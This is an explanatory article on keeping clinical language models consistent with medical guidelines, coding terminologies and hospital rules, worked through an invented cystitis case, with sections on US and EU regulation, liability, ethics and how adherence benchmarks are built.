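# Keeping clinical language models to medical guidelines, terminology and institutional standards

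## Clinical standards and how a language model can depart from them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Hospitals now use these models to draft clinical notes and assign diagnosis codes, and doctors and patients ask them medical questions. Standards for all of this work already existed. Expert bodies publish guidelines on which treatment suits which patient, standards organisations maintain official lists of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and each hospital adds its own rules. A note or recommendation has to meet all of these standards at once, but a model can write fluent, medically sensible prose that meets none of them.

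### Guidelines and their grades

In a clinical practice guideline, an expert body recommends how to care for a defined group of patients. A panel collects the studies on a question, weighs benefits against harms and writes recommendations, ideally grading each one. Some panels work for public bodies, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which covers England, and the World Health Organization, whose guidelines are for all countries. Many others work for specialty societies, which typically develop their guidelines independently of one another, as Xie and Du point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026).

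For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected clinical practice guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. After excluding consensus statements, position papers and documents from before 2015, they still had 3,418 documents, from which they extracted 32,155 recommendations.

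These recommendations are advice. The opening page of NICE's *Urinary tract infection (lower)* (2018) carries the usual reminder that clinicians should take the guideline fully into account, alongside the patient's needs, preferences and values, but that applying it is not mandatory. (What weight a court gives it is another matter.)

Readers of a recommendation need to know both how sure the panel is of the facts and how firmly it stands behind the advice. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), a method endorsed by more than 100 organisations, rates the two separately. Reed Siemieniuk and Gordon Guyatt explain the procedure in BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. For each outcome, such as cure or a side effect, the panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence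 from observational studies at low. The panel can lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five faults: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (for example, studying the wrong patients or a substitute for the outcome that matters) and publication bias. More rarely, it raises the rating, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose. The overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision. These ratings require judgement, so two careful people can rate the same evidence differently.

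A recommendation is strong if all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, and weak, or "conditional", if informed people would differ, so that doctor and patient have to decide together. According to Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, panels make a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad and, in general, only on evidence of high or moderate certainty. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* lists some exceptions: a panel may make a strong recommendation on poor evidence if the benefit is clear, the risk minimal and the cost low, or if no safe alternative exists.

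Other bodies use different labels but also rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the evidence for it. The American Urological Association (AUA) prints both ratings after each recommendation, as in "Strong Recommendation; Evidence Level: Grade B". The two ratings can differ widely. In its March revision, the European Association of Urology, EAU (2026), strongly recommends against amoxicillin and related antibiotics for bladder infections, on level 3 evidence. It gives only a weak recommendation to screen pregnant women for symptomless bacteria in the urine and treat them, although a meta-analysis at level 1a, the top of its scale, found a benefit. Most of the trials in that meta-analysis date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the panel has little confidence in them.

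Clinical guidelines often express the strength of a recommendation through a single verb, so a language model that swaps the verb when paraphrasing changes the advice. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment of chronic lung allograft dysfunction* uses "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a conditional one. NICE uses "offer" and "consider" in much the same way. When Xie and Du had a model translate Chinese guidelines on a class of diabetes drugs into formal rules, nine of the 111 errors in their audit concerned the strength or direction of a recommendation, such as changing "should be considered" to "recommend".

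### A patient with cystitis

An invented patient, aged 58, has had burning when urinating and a frequent, urgent need to go for two days. She has no fever, flank pain, vaginal discharge or blood in the urine. By the EAU's definition, this is cystitis, a symptomatic infection limited to the bladder. It is also uncomplicated under the 2025 classification of the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA), which, according to NEJM Clinician, uses that term only for infections confined to the bladder in people without fever.

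A blood test puts the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, at 52 ml a minute, compared with 90 or more in a healthy young adult. Her doctor is considering nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that reaches the urine through the kidneys and acts there. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, explained in *Nitrofurantoin now contraindicated in most patients with an estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2014) that weak kidneys secrete less of the drug, so the infection may survive and side effects become more likely.

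NICE therefore makes the drug a first choice for non-pregnant women only if their eGFR is 45 or more, so this patient, whose eGFR is 52, may have it. The dose is 100 mg in modified-release form, twice a day for three days. If the eGFR is between 30 and 44, a doctor may use the drug with caution against bacteria that resist, or probably resist, several drugs, provided the likely benefit outweighs the risk. EAU rules it out below 30.

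The doctor reaches that prescription by following a decision pathway, the ordered conditions and actions by which a guideline leads from a patient's findings to a recommendation. The doctor establishes that she is not pregnant and looks for signs of a kidney infection or anything worse, then considers whether she should start an antibiotic now or keep a back-up prescription in case she is no better in 48 hours. The doctor also checks her earlier urine cultures, recent antibiotics and eGFR, and local resistance figures. The doctor selects a drug, dose and number of days from NICE's table only after these steps.

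### Terminologies and house rules

Her visit also has to be recorded as data. Health systems do this with terminologies, which are controlled lists of medical concepts or categories with official codes. Four of them come up very often.

SNOMED CT, maintained by the non-profit SNOMED International, is the most detailed. It numbers each clinical concept and links the concepts, so that software can work out that acute cystitis is a kind of cystitis and that cystitis is a disorder of the bladder. Record systems use it to store what the clinician found. ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, is used to count cases and handle payment, and US hospitals put its codes on insurance claims. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, lists drugs by ingredient, strength and form, and links brand names to their generic equivalents.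 Xie and Du's system sometimes failed to match a brand to its RxNorm entry. LOINC, from the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, identifies tests and measurements, so that an eGFR from one laboratory means the same thing in another hospital's record. It also labels parts of documents. In the data file behind the US label for Macrobid, a brand of nitrofurantoin, LOINC code 34070-3 marks the section on contraindications.

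Each of these coding systems is a closed list that its maintainers publish in dated releases. A code that looks plausible is still invalid if it is not in the release.

An institutional standard is a rule that a hospital or health system sets for itself. Examples include the list of drugs it stocks (the formulary), its antibiotic policy, its order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a common condition) and its policy on what a note must contain. Such rules tend to start from national guidelines and become much more specific. *AHAH*, an antibiotic protocol from Oxford, lists five oral drugs for a lower urinary infection, in an order that depends on the eGFR. It lists nitrofurantoin first at an eGFR of 45 or more, after cefalexin and fosfomycin between 30 and 45, and not at all below 30.

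The same protocol mentions two neighbouring organisations that use different products. Oxford Health gives the modified-release 100 mg dose, while Oxford University Hospitals (OUH) does not have that form on its formulary and gives 50 mg four times a day. In the United States, the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) publishes its own outpatient guidance with its own first- and second-line treatments. A newcomer could not work out from general medical knowledge which product each organisation uses.

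### How a model writes, and what the process leaves out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

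A language model's parameters, the numbers that turn text into probabilities, come from training on a vast body of older writing and normally stay fixed afterwards.

That loop does not include looking up a guideline. The training text very likely contains several kidney-function limits for nitrofurantoin, from different years and countries. The model's probabilities reflect how and how often each limit appeared, but do not mark which one is now in force. Revising a guideline after training does not change the model's parameters.

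A language model generates codes the same way it generates prose. Suppose the text ends in "N30.0", the start of the ICD-10-CM codes for acute cystitis, and the model gives 70% probability to the digit 0, 25% to the digit 1 and the remaining 5% to other digits. Only 0 and 1 complete a real code, but nothing in the generation loop sets the probability of the other digits to zero. Many developers add a document search, a lookup or a filter, but the model has none of these on its own.

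A model can match a guideline it has never seen. Tan and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, had matched recommendations published later. Some of these recommendations were carried over from an earlier edition, such as the yearly flu vaccine for everyone from six months of age. Another, on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery, resembled advice that had been in print since 2019. The model may have matched a recommendation to try motivational interviewing with reluctant gamblers by doing little more than sounding encouraging.

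### Four departures

A model that advises on this patient and then writes up her visit can go wrong in at least four ways.

A language model may suggest the wrong drug, such as ciprofloxacin for cystitis. Ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, would probably work. But according to NEJM Clinician's summary, IDSA's earlier guideline excluded fluoroquinolones from first-line treatment "despite their effectiveness", and EAU strongly recommends against using them for cystitis. The objection is to their disabling and potentially long-lasting side effects, which led the European Commission to restrict them in March 2019. In cystitis, doctors should use one only when the usual antibiotics are unsuitable. However, *AHAH* gives ciprofloxacin as the oral option against *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that nitrofurantoin is not active against. Whether suggesting ciprofloxacin departs from clinical standards depends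 on the patient, so a filter that blocked the drug's name would also block appropriate suggestions.

A subtler failure is to recommend the right drug without considering kidney function. Suppose the model suggests nitrofurantoin, 100 mg modified-release twice a day for three days, without considering the patient's eGFR. The prescription agrees with NICE, but the steps behind it do not. Given a woman with the same symptoms and an eGFR of 38, the same model may well write the same prescription, although she should not normally have the drug. Below 45, the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service warns of nerve damage and of too little nitrofurantoin reaching the urine. The service suggests a baseline eGFR when the prescriber suspects kidney impairment or plans long-term use, so a healthy 24-year-old might reasonably go without one, but the second woman's reduced function is already on record. Scoring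 only the final answer would miss the fault, so a proper definition of adherence covers the steps by which a model reaches its recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

A model can also get the diagnosis code wrong. This example uses the American ICD-10-CM, since English hospitals use another version of the classification. ICD-10-CM has two codes for acute cystitis, N30.00 without blood in the urine and N30.01 with it, and the patient's is N30.00. If the model writes N30.07, it has produced an invented code, which has the right format but is not in the release. A simple lookup catches that. If the model writes N10, acute pyelonephritis, it has produced a misassigned code. N10 exists, so it passes the lookup, but it puts a kidney infection she does not have into her record. It also makes her treatment look like a mistake, because nitrofurantoin is not indicated for pyelonephritis.

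Finally, the model may follow NICE exactly, including the kidney check, but order the modified-release form at OUH, where it is not on the formulary. The harm is small because NICE lists 50 mg four times a day as the substitute and a pharmacist can make the swap, but someone has to notice the problem. The same order would be fine at Oxford Health.

### Knowing, applying and citing

Saying that a model "knows the guidelines" can mean that it recognizes their recommendations, cites the right guideline or applies the recommendations, and Tan and colleagues tested each ability separately. For each recommendation, they had a model write a conversation in which a clinician applies it. To test knowledge, they gave the tested model the conversation and asked it to identify the recommendation. To test citation, they also asked for the guideline's title. To test application, they cut the conversation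 off just before the clinician acts on the recommendation, had the tested model write the next reply, and had another model judge whether that reply agreed with the guideline. GPT-5 identified 79% of the recommendations, applied 63% and gave the right title for 30%.

In the cystitis patient's case, a model can get one of the three right and another wrong. If asked directly for NICE's kidney limit, it may correctly answer 45. In a long chat where the patient mentions in passing that her kidneys "aren't great", the same model may recommend a prescription without asking for her eGFR. Or it may ask for her eGFR, choose a suitable treatment, and cite a guideline that does not exist. It may also cite a real guideline for advice that the document does not contain. A doctor needs a correct citation to verify the answer, but the patient's treatment depends on how the model applies the guidance.

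### Conformity and correctness

An output conforms if it agrees with the relevant document, whereas its correctness depends on what is good for the patient. The two mostly coincide, because panels write guidelines with that aim, but they can differ, as the UK limit on nitrofurantoin shows. Until 2014 the contraindication applied to patients with a creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) below 60 ml a minute. The MHRA then reviewed the evidence. Bacteria were becoming resistant to the standard alternatives, and the broad-spectrum substitutes carried a risk of *Clostridium difficile* colitis. The regulator concluded that the evidence no longer supported the old limit and changed it to an eGFR, another measure of kidney function, of 45.

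If the patient weighs 63 kg, her creatinine clearance is about 50. Refusing her nitrofurantoin on kidney grounds met the standard under the old limit but would have no basis under the new one. The limit is still 60 in the version of the American label that took effect in February, RemedyRepack's *Macrobid (Nitrofurantoin Capsules, USP)* (2026).

An output can also conform to a standard and be wrong. If she once had jaundice from nitrofurantoin, she should not take it again, yet a prescription for it would still meet the kidney-function condition in NICE's table. A justified departure is a decision against a guideline for a stated reason that fits the particular patient. For example, if her eGFR were 41, a penicillin allergy ruled out pivmecillinam, trimethoprim had failed last month and the pharmacy had run out of fosfomycin, a doctor might prescribe three days of nitrofurantoin and write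 down why, although NICE reserves the drug at that eGFR for multidrug-resistant bacteria. Software that checked prescriptions only against NICE's eGFR rule would flag this one and pass the one written despite her earlier jaundice.

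## Why law and medical ethics require conformity

Neither American nor English law imposes a general duty to follow clinical guidelines. A doctor who prescribes nitrofurantoin at an eGFR of 41 for a good, documented reason breaks no statute. The law gives guidelines force indirectly. In the United States, a program that shows a doctor the guideline behind its advice can avoid regulation as a medical device. After an injury, a court in either country may hear the guideline as evidence of what a careful doctor would have done. By contrast, US law directly requires particular code sets in electronic claims and imposes heavy penalties for some incorrect codes.

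### The American exemption for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some software for clinicians out of that definition. The current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January. A software function has to meet all four criteria:

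1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
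4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Under criterion 1, a single laboratory result, such as the cystitis patient's eGFR of 52, is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it remains a device. Software that analyses a photograph for a medical purpose also remains a device, even if the photograph was not taken for medical use.

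In criterion 2, Congress named clinical guidelines, along with peer-reviewed studies, as examples of medical information. Under FDA's added quality test, a fact about a patient counts if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to her care. FDA explains in a footnote that these sources reflect widely accepted knowledge and rest on scientific evidence, and it lists clinical guidelines among them. In one of FDA's examples, a program turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program, but the same program stays under the agency's oversight if it relies on information that nobody can trace to an accepted source.

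Software meets Criterion 3 if it lists treatment options, ranked or unranked, but not if it gives a specific directive. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic for the clinician to consider, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is close to the cystitis case, but it is unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. The Oxford protocol includes five oral drugs, so a chatbot that named only nitrofurantoin would have a weaker case for avoiding the device rules than one that put it at the top of a list.

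Criterion 4 exists because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes both errors more likely, so FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the criterion. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, even if it comes with a clear explanation.

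For everything else, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, and the sources, including the date or version of a guideline. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and on whose data. The output should show what is known and what is missing about the individual patient. In FDA's example of a program for end-stage kidney disease, the doctor sees how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected input was missing from the record. For cystitis, the software would print the eGFR of 52 next to the limit of 45, or state that the record contains no eGFR. If the model had picked the right drug without taking kidney function into account, this output would misrepresent the basis for its choice.

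### Three chatbots against the four criteria

Three hypothetical chatbots give the same correct advice about the cystitis patient, with nitrofurantoin at the top of a short list. The first serves doctors and cites a guideline with its date. The second also serves doctors but cannot name a source. The third cites the guideline but advises the patient directly.

| Criterion | For doctors, cites a guideline | For doctors, no source | For patients, cites a guideline |
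|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it reads only text and single results | Met, on the same condition | Met, on the same condition |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Doubtful | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met | Met | Not met |
| 4. Basis open to a professional's review | Met only if the citation is the real basis and the maker discloses the rest | Not met | Not met |
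| Likely result | Outside device regulation | Device | Device |

These entries apply the guidance to invented products, and FDA might judge a real one differently. The least certain entry is the one that favours the chatbot that cites guidelines, because a language model can produce a recommendation from its parameters and attach a real guideline afterwards. A doctor who opens that guideline is then reviewing something the software never used. FDA also expects more than a citation. In one of its examples, the maker of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and gives summary results. The program is still a device, because doctors cannot tell which inputs it used, how independent the validation data were, or which variables drove the recommendation. A company that builds its chatbot on another firm's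 language model may not have this information either.

The chatbot without sources is a device even though its advice is right, because the exemption depends on whether a doctor is in a position to catch an error. That is arguably a more practical test than accuracy, since nobody can certify in advance every answer a chatbot will give.

FDA considers software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers a device, however well it cites its sources, because the exemption covers only software that advises professionals. In practice, a chatbot for patients may still avoid regulation. The agency has other policies under which it leaves some lower-risk functions alone, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it never intended a medical use.

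### Two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use language models and other generative AI. On the paper's web page, FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The paper doesn't require manufacturers to do anything, but it is a sign of where the agency may go.

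*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) centres on a grid with two axes. The first is what the software does, divided into four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Lenz compares these axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the existing standard for managing device risk, since less oversight makes an error more likely to reach the patient.

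A chatbot that explains to the cystitis patient what nitrofurantoin is would be near the bottom of the activity axis. If it tells her to take the capsules left over from last year, it directs an action. The same chatbot can do both within ten minutes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper raises the problem of conversations that become more directive as they go on. The discussion paper also notes that an instruction is still an instruction when the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor". Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter on behalf of industry, accepts this point. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, the American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position on mental health chatbots,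 arguing that a simple disclaimer should not be enough to escape regulatory review.

FDA is considering whether patients are riskier users than doctors because they are less able to judge an output for themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming that they are. It would look at the whole path from output to action, so a tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment would rate as lower risk than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Chamber's low-risk example relies on a professional coming between the output and the treatment. Without one, the last safeguard is the patient's own ability to spot an error.

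The Chamber also worries that, under the grid, a small difference in how a maker describes a product could greatly change the maker's obligations. Makers would then design products to avoid obligations rather than to reduce risk. That seems right, and the existing exemption already has this problem. Software that shows the same text is exempt when the user is a nurse but counts as a device when the user is her patient.

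The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to testing, similar to the evaluation of doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Developers would run the device on benchmarks of knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour, then confirm the results clinically, for example through "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a live clinic but its output does not affect care. Lenz points out that the paper does not discuss how a developer should define what the device is supposed to do, although acceptance criteria have to come from that definition. Guidelines are the obvious basis for defining what a chatbot that advises on treatment should do, but a developer would still have to choose which guideline and edition to use, and what to count as a good reason for departing from it.

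Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists more fundamental gaps in the FDA's paper, which does not settle which generative functions are devices or how the grid corresponds to the three legal classes of device. Formal policy could be months or years away. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

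### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, even if it shows the doctor its source. Software that only finds and displays a document is not a device. The distinction depends on whether the software uses an individual patient's data. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade body Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program that uses such data to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses is a device in respect of that function. The court was applying the older directive, but its reasoning also holds under the regulation. Software therefore has a medical purpose when it goes beyond looking up the eGFR limit for nitrofurantoin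 and checks a particular patient's eGFR against it.

Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software by the decisions it informs. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent "notified body" must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold.

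An AI system that is a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body also counts as high-risk under the AI Act of 2024. Its provider must manage risks, govern the training data, keep logs and documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The article on human oversight expressly refers to automation bias. These duties do not refer to clinical guidelines, but a provider can hardly document that a system's treatment advice is accurate without some standard of correct treatment.

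A treatment chatbot with a medical purpose is already a device under the Medical Device Regulation, but the date when the EU AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to such products may change. The Act's 2024 text sets it at 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly and would come through device law instead. Neither proposal would change the chatbot's status as a device.

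### Codes in claims

The duty to conform is explicit for codes. Regulations under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) name the code sets that providers and insurers must use in electronic claims. Diagnoses are coded in ICD-10-CM, and inpatient hospital procedures in a companion list, ICD-10-PCS. Physicians' services are coded in CPT, the AMA's list of procedures, together with a federal supplement called HCPCS. Dentists have their own list, and retail pharmacies identify drugs by National Drug Code. The legal basis for using SNOMED CT, RxNorm and LOINC is mainly in other federal rules, which cover the exchange of records between certified systems.

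The code must also be valid on the date of care, not the date of the claim. ICD-10-CM changes every October, so a model can be wrong if it codes an old visit from the newest release or today's visit from what it learned in training.

An invented code such as N30.07 usually causes only delay, because the payer's software rejects it. A valid code for the wrong condition is more dangerous because the software accepts it. Suppose the cystitis patient lived in the United States and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for her visit. CPT's 2021 rules for office visits gave cystitis as an example of an uncomplicated acute illness and pyelonephritis as an example of a more complex one, an acute illness with systemic symptoms. If the clinician writes a prescription in either case, that difference can raise the visit from level 3 to level 4. A model that writes N10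 instead of N30.00 can therefore help to justify a larger bill for the same ten-minute visit.

The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to present one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud. The falsehood must also be material, which broadly means the kind that would affect payment. Liability is three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A single unintentional error by a model is not fraud, but a hospital is much more exposed to liability if its audits keep finding the same inflated code and it leaves the model running. The hospital must also return any overpayments it identifies, normally within 60 days, or face liability for keeping them.

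Software makers can also face legal action. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a vendor of electronic health records, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer in exchange for an alert that prompted doctors about pain treatment. According to the department, Practice Fusion let drug companies help select the guidelines behind its alerts, and the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. The case centred on a kickback, which makes it different from an ordinary modelling error, but prosecutors treated the decision support tool's departure from accepted standards as part of the wrongdoing.

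### Guidelines as evidence in negligence cases

An injured patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. In England, a doctor meets that standard under *Bolam* (1957) if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion has to withstand logical analysis. American states word their tests differently, but most judge the doctor against what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done in the circumstances. Courts in both countries rely mainly on expert witnesses.

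Expert witnesses introduce guidelines as evidence. The patient's expert uses a guideline to show what competent doctors do if the doctor departed from it, and the doctor's expert uses it as a defence if she followed it. In US federal courts, a recognised guideline can be read into evidence as a "learned treatise" once its authority is established and an expert has relied on it or been questioned about it. It is still only one piece of evidence, and the other side can show that it was out of date or written for different patients, or that respectable bodies disagree, as they do on the minimum kidney function for prescribing nitrofurantoin.

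Maine once tried to give guidelines more weight. From the early 1990s, doctors in a few specialties could plead compliance with listed guidelines as a defence, while patients could not use the same guidelines against them. Few defendants used this defence. In general, following a guideline still helps a doctor's case but does not guarantee that she wins, and a doctor who departs from one is expected to explain why.

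Suppose a chatbot suggests nitrofurantoin for a patient with an eGFR of 38, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient suffers nerve damage. The court will compare the doctor with a competent doctor, who would have checked the eGFR. The chatbot's suggestion is at most one of the circumstances the court considers. The doctor will probably have to answer for any departure from the guideline, so she has a strong practical interest in software that follows it or at least shows her where it doesn't.

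### Who should answer for a model's error

Doctors' organisations think this arrangement puts too much responsibility on their members. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups pressed the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA has separately called for liability to fall on the appropriate parties and for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

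The industry's case is less direct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the risk rating to reflect whether a qualified human reviews the output before anyone acts on it. That is a reasonable way to describe risk, but the more credit a product gets for human review, the more depends on the reviewer catching its mistakes. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that the reviewer will catch them.

FDA can decide only part of this, since courts and legislatures decide who pays damages to an injured patient. FDA can require a manufacturer to test and monitor a device, and in its paper it asks for views on how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. Its thinking is clearer on the makers of underlying language models. They could file confidential information with the agency for device companies to refer to, but those companies would still have to demonstrate safety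 and effectiveness themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The provider groups are right about some errors but not others. If the model has learned the wrong kidney limit, the developer can fix it but an individual doctor cannot. If a doctor knows that her patient once had jaundice from nitrofurantoin and never tells the software, only she could have prevented the harm. Nobody is well placed to notice some other errors, such as those that arise when an unannounced update to the underlying model changes how often it checks the eGFR. It makes more sense for the developer of the finished product to look for these, since it can rerun its tests after each update and a clinic usually cannot.

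European law is shifting liability towards developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against that kind of harm. A failure to meet medical device rules therefore becomes evidence in a damages claim.

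When a chatbot advises a patient directly, there is no doctor to share the blame. Plaintiffs sued OpenAI in 2026 over medical advice, but their complaints are allegations and do not establish what a chatbot wrote, whether the answer was defective or careless, or whether it caused an injury. A medical guideline could help a court judge whether the answer was defective or careless, because it records what sound advice would have contained, but the court would first have to decide whether to hold a chatbot to a doctor's standard.

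### The ethical case and the case for judgement

Medical ethics requires conformity for reasons that do not depend on legal enforcement. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including human well-being and safety, autonomy, equity, transparency and accountability.

The simplest argument for conformity is safety. A guideline panel has usually weighed more evidence than any one doctor can read, and readers can't tell from a model's fluent answer whether it reflects that evidence. A widely used model that is wrong about nitrofurantoin also repeats the error in every clinic that relies on it, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake harms only some of her own patients.

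Conformity also supports equal treatment, because two women with the same infection and the same kidney function should get the same advice, however they phrase the question. But a standard can itself treat patients unequally, and applying it consistently spreads that inequality. A common formula for eGFR used to multiply the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an eGFR of 41 to 47.5, above NICE's minimum of 45 for nitrofurantoin. Software that applied the formula and the minimum faithfully would have treated two patients with identical blood tests differently because of their race. NICE dropped the adjustment in 2021.

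Informed consent is one reason a model should preserve the exact strength of a guideline's recommendations as well as their content. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. If a model changes a guideline's "consider" to "offer", the patient may never learn that she had a choice.

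Accountability requires that someone be able to reconstruct why the patient got this drug, and a named guideline with a date makes that possible. Pierce (2026), in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, reports that the AMA has adopted a policy of developing standards for AI decision support, with requirements such as evidence attribution and explainability. These requirements are much like FDA's criterion 4, but the AMA presents them as a way for physicians to understand, evaluate and trust the tools.

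The serious objection to requiring conformity is that compliance can displace judgement. The World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics requires physicians always to exercise independent professional judgement, and a physician who approves whatever matches the guideline is not doing so. Doctors also have incentives to agree with the software. Agreeing takes one click and leaves a record that looks good in court, whereas disagreeing takes time, needs a written reason, and exposes the doctor to blame if things go badly. Over time, a busy doctor may stop asking whether the guideline fits the patient.

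This objection applies to designs that make the guideline effortless to follow and tedious to depart from, not to showing doctors the guideline. It is also a reason to keep justified departures easy to record. It weakens an assumption found in both the American exemption and much of the ethics guidance, that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will do so. FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to establish whether their software meets criterion 4. A useful test for a chatbot would present doctors, without warning, with a recommendation that matches the guideline but is wrong for the patient, such as nitrofurantoin for the woman with the history of jaundice, and count how many reject it.

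## Measuring adherence to guidelines

Most research measures the models themselves rather than doctors, which requires many patients for whom the guideline's answer is known. Hospital records rarely supply them because a record shows what a doctor did, not which recommendation applied. *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a study of cancer treatment, identifies the small number of verified clinical cases as a limit on this kind of testing. Most researchers therefore start with a guideline and invent patients to fit it. They can produce tens of thousands of cases this way, but language models do nearly all of the work, and every step can change what the final score means.

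### From a guideline to a scored answer

To test adherence to NICE's rule on nitrofurantoin, for example, a model first reads the guideline and extracts the recommendation with its conditions, such as the minimum eGFR. A second prompt turns the recommendation into a patient case, perhaps one much like the 58-year-old with cystitis. The tested model advises the patient, and another model, the judge, compares the advice with the recommendation and scores it.

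Tan and colleagues had people check 1,160 recommendations extracted from 106 documents, and about 97% were at least partly right. Some of the failures came from passages headed "committee comments", which sound like recommendations but are not. The choice of documents also affects the measurement. Their collection, which GPT-4o filtered, includes NICE's 2025 appraisal of tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer. NICE uses appraisals to decide whether the health service should fund a drug, so a model that leaves out tebentafusp has not necessarily given bad clinical advice.

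Generated patient cases tend to contain the facts needed to apply the rule and little else. If a case gives the eGFR in its second sentence, the test cannot show whether the model would have looked for it.

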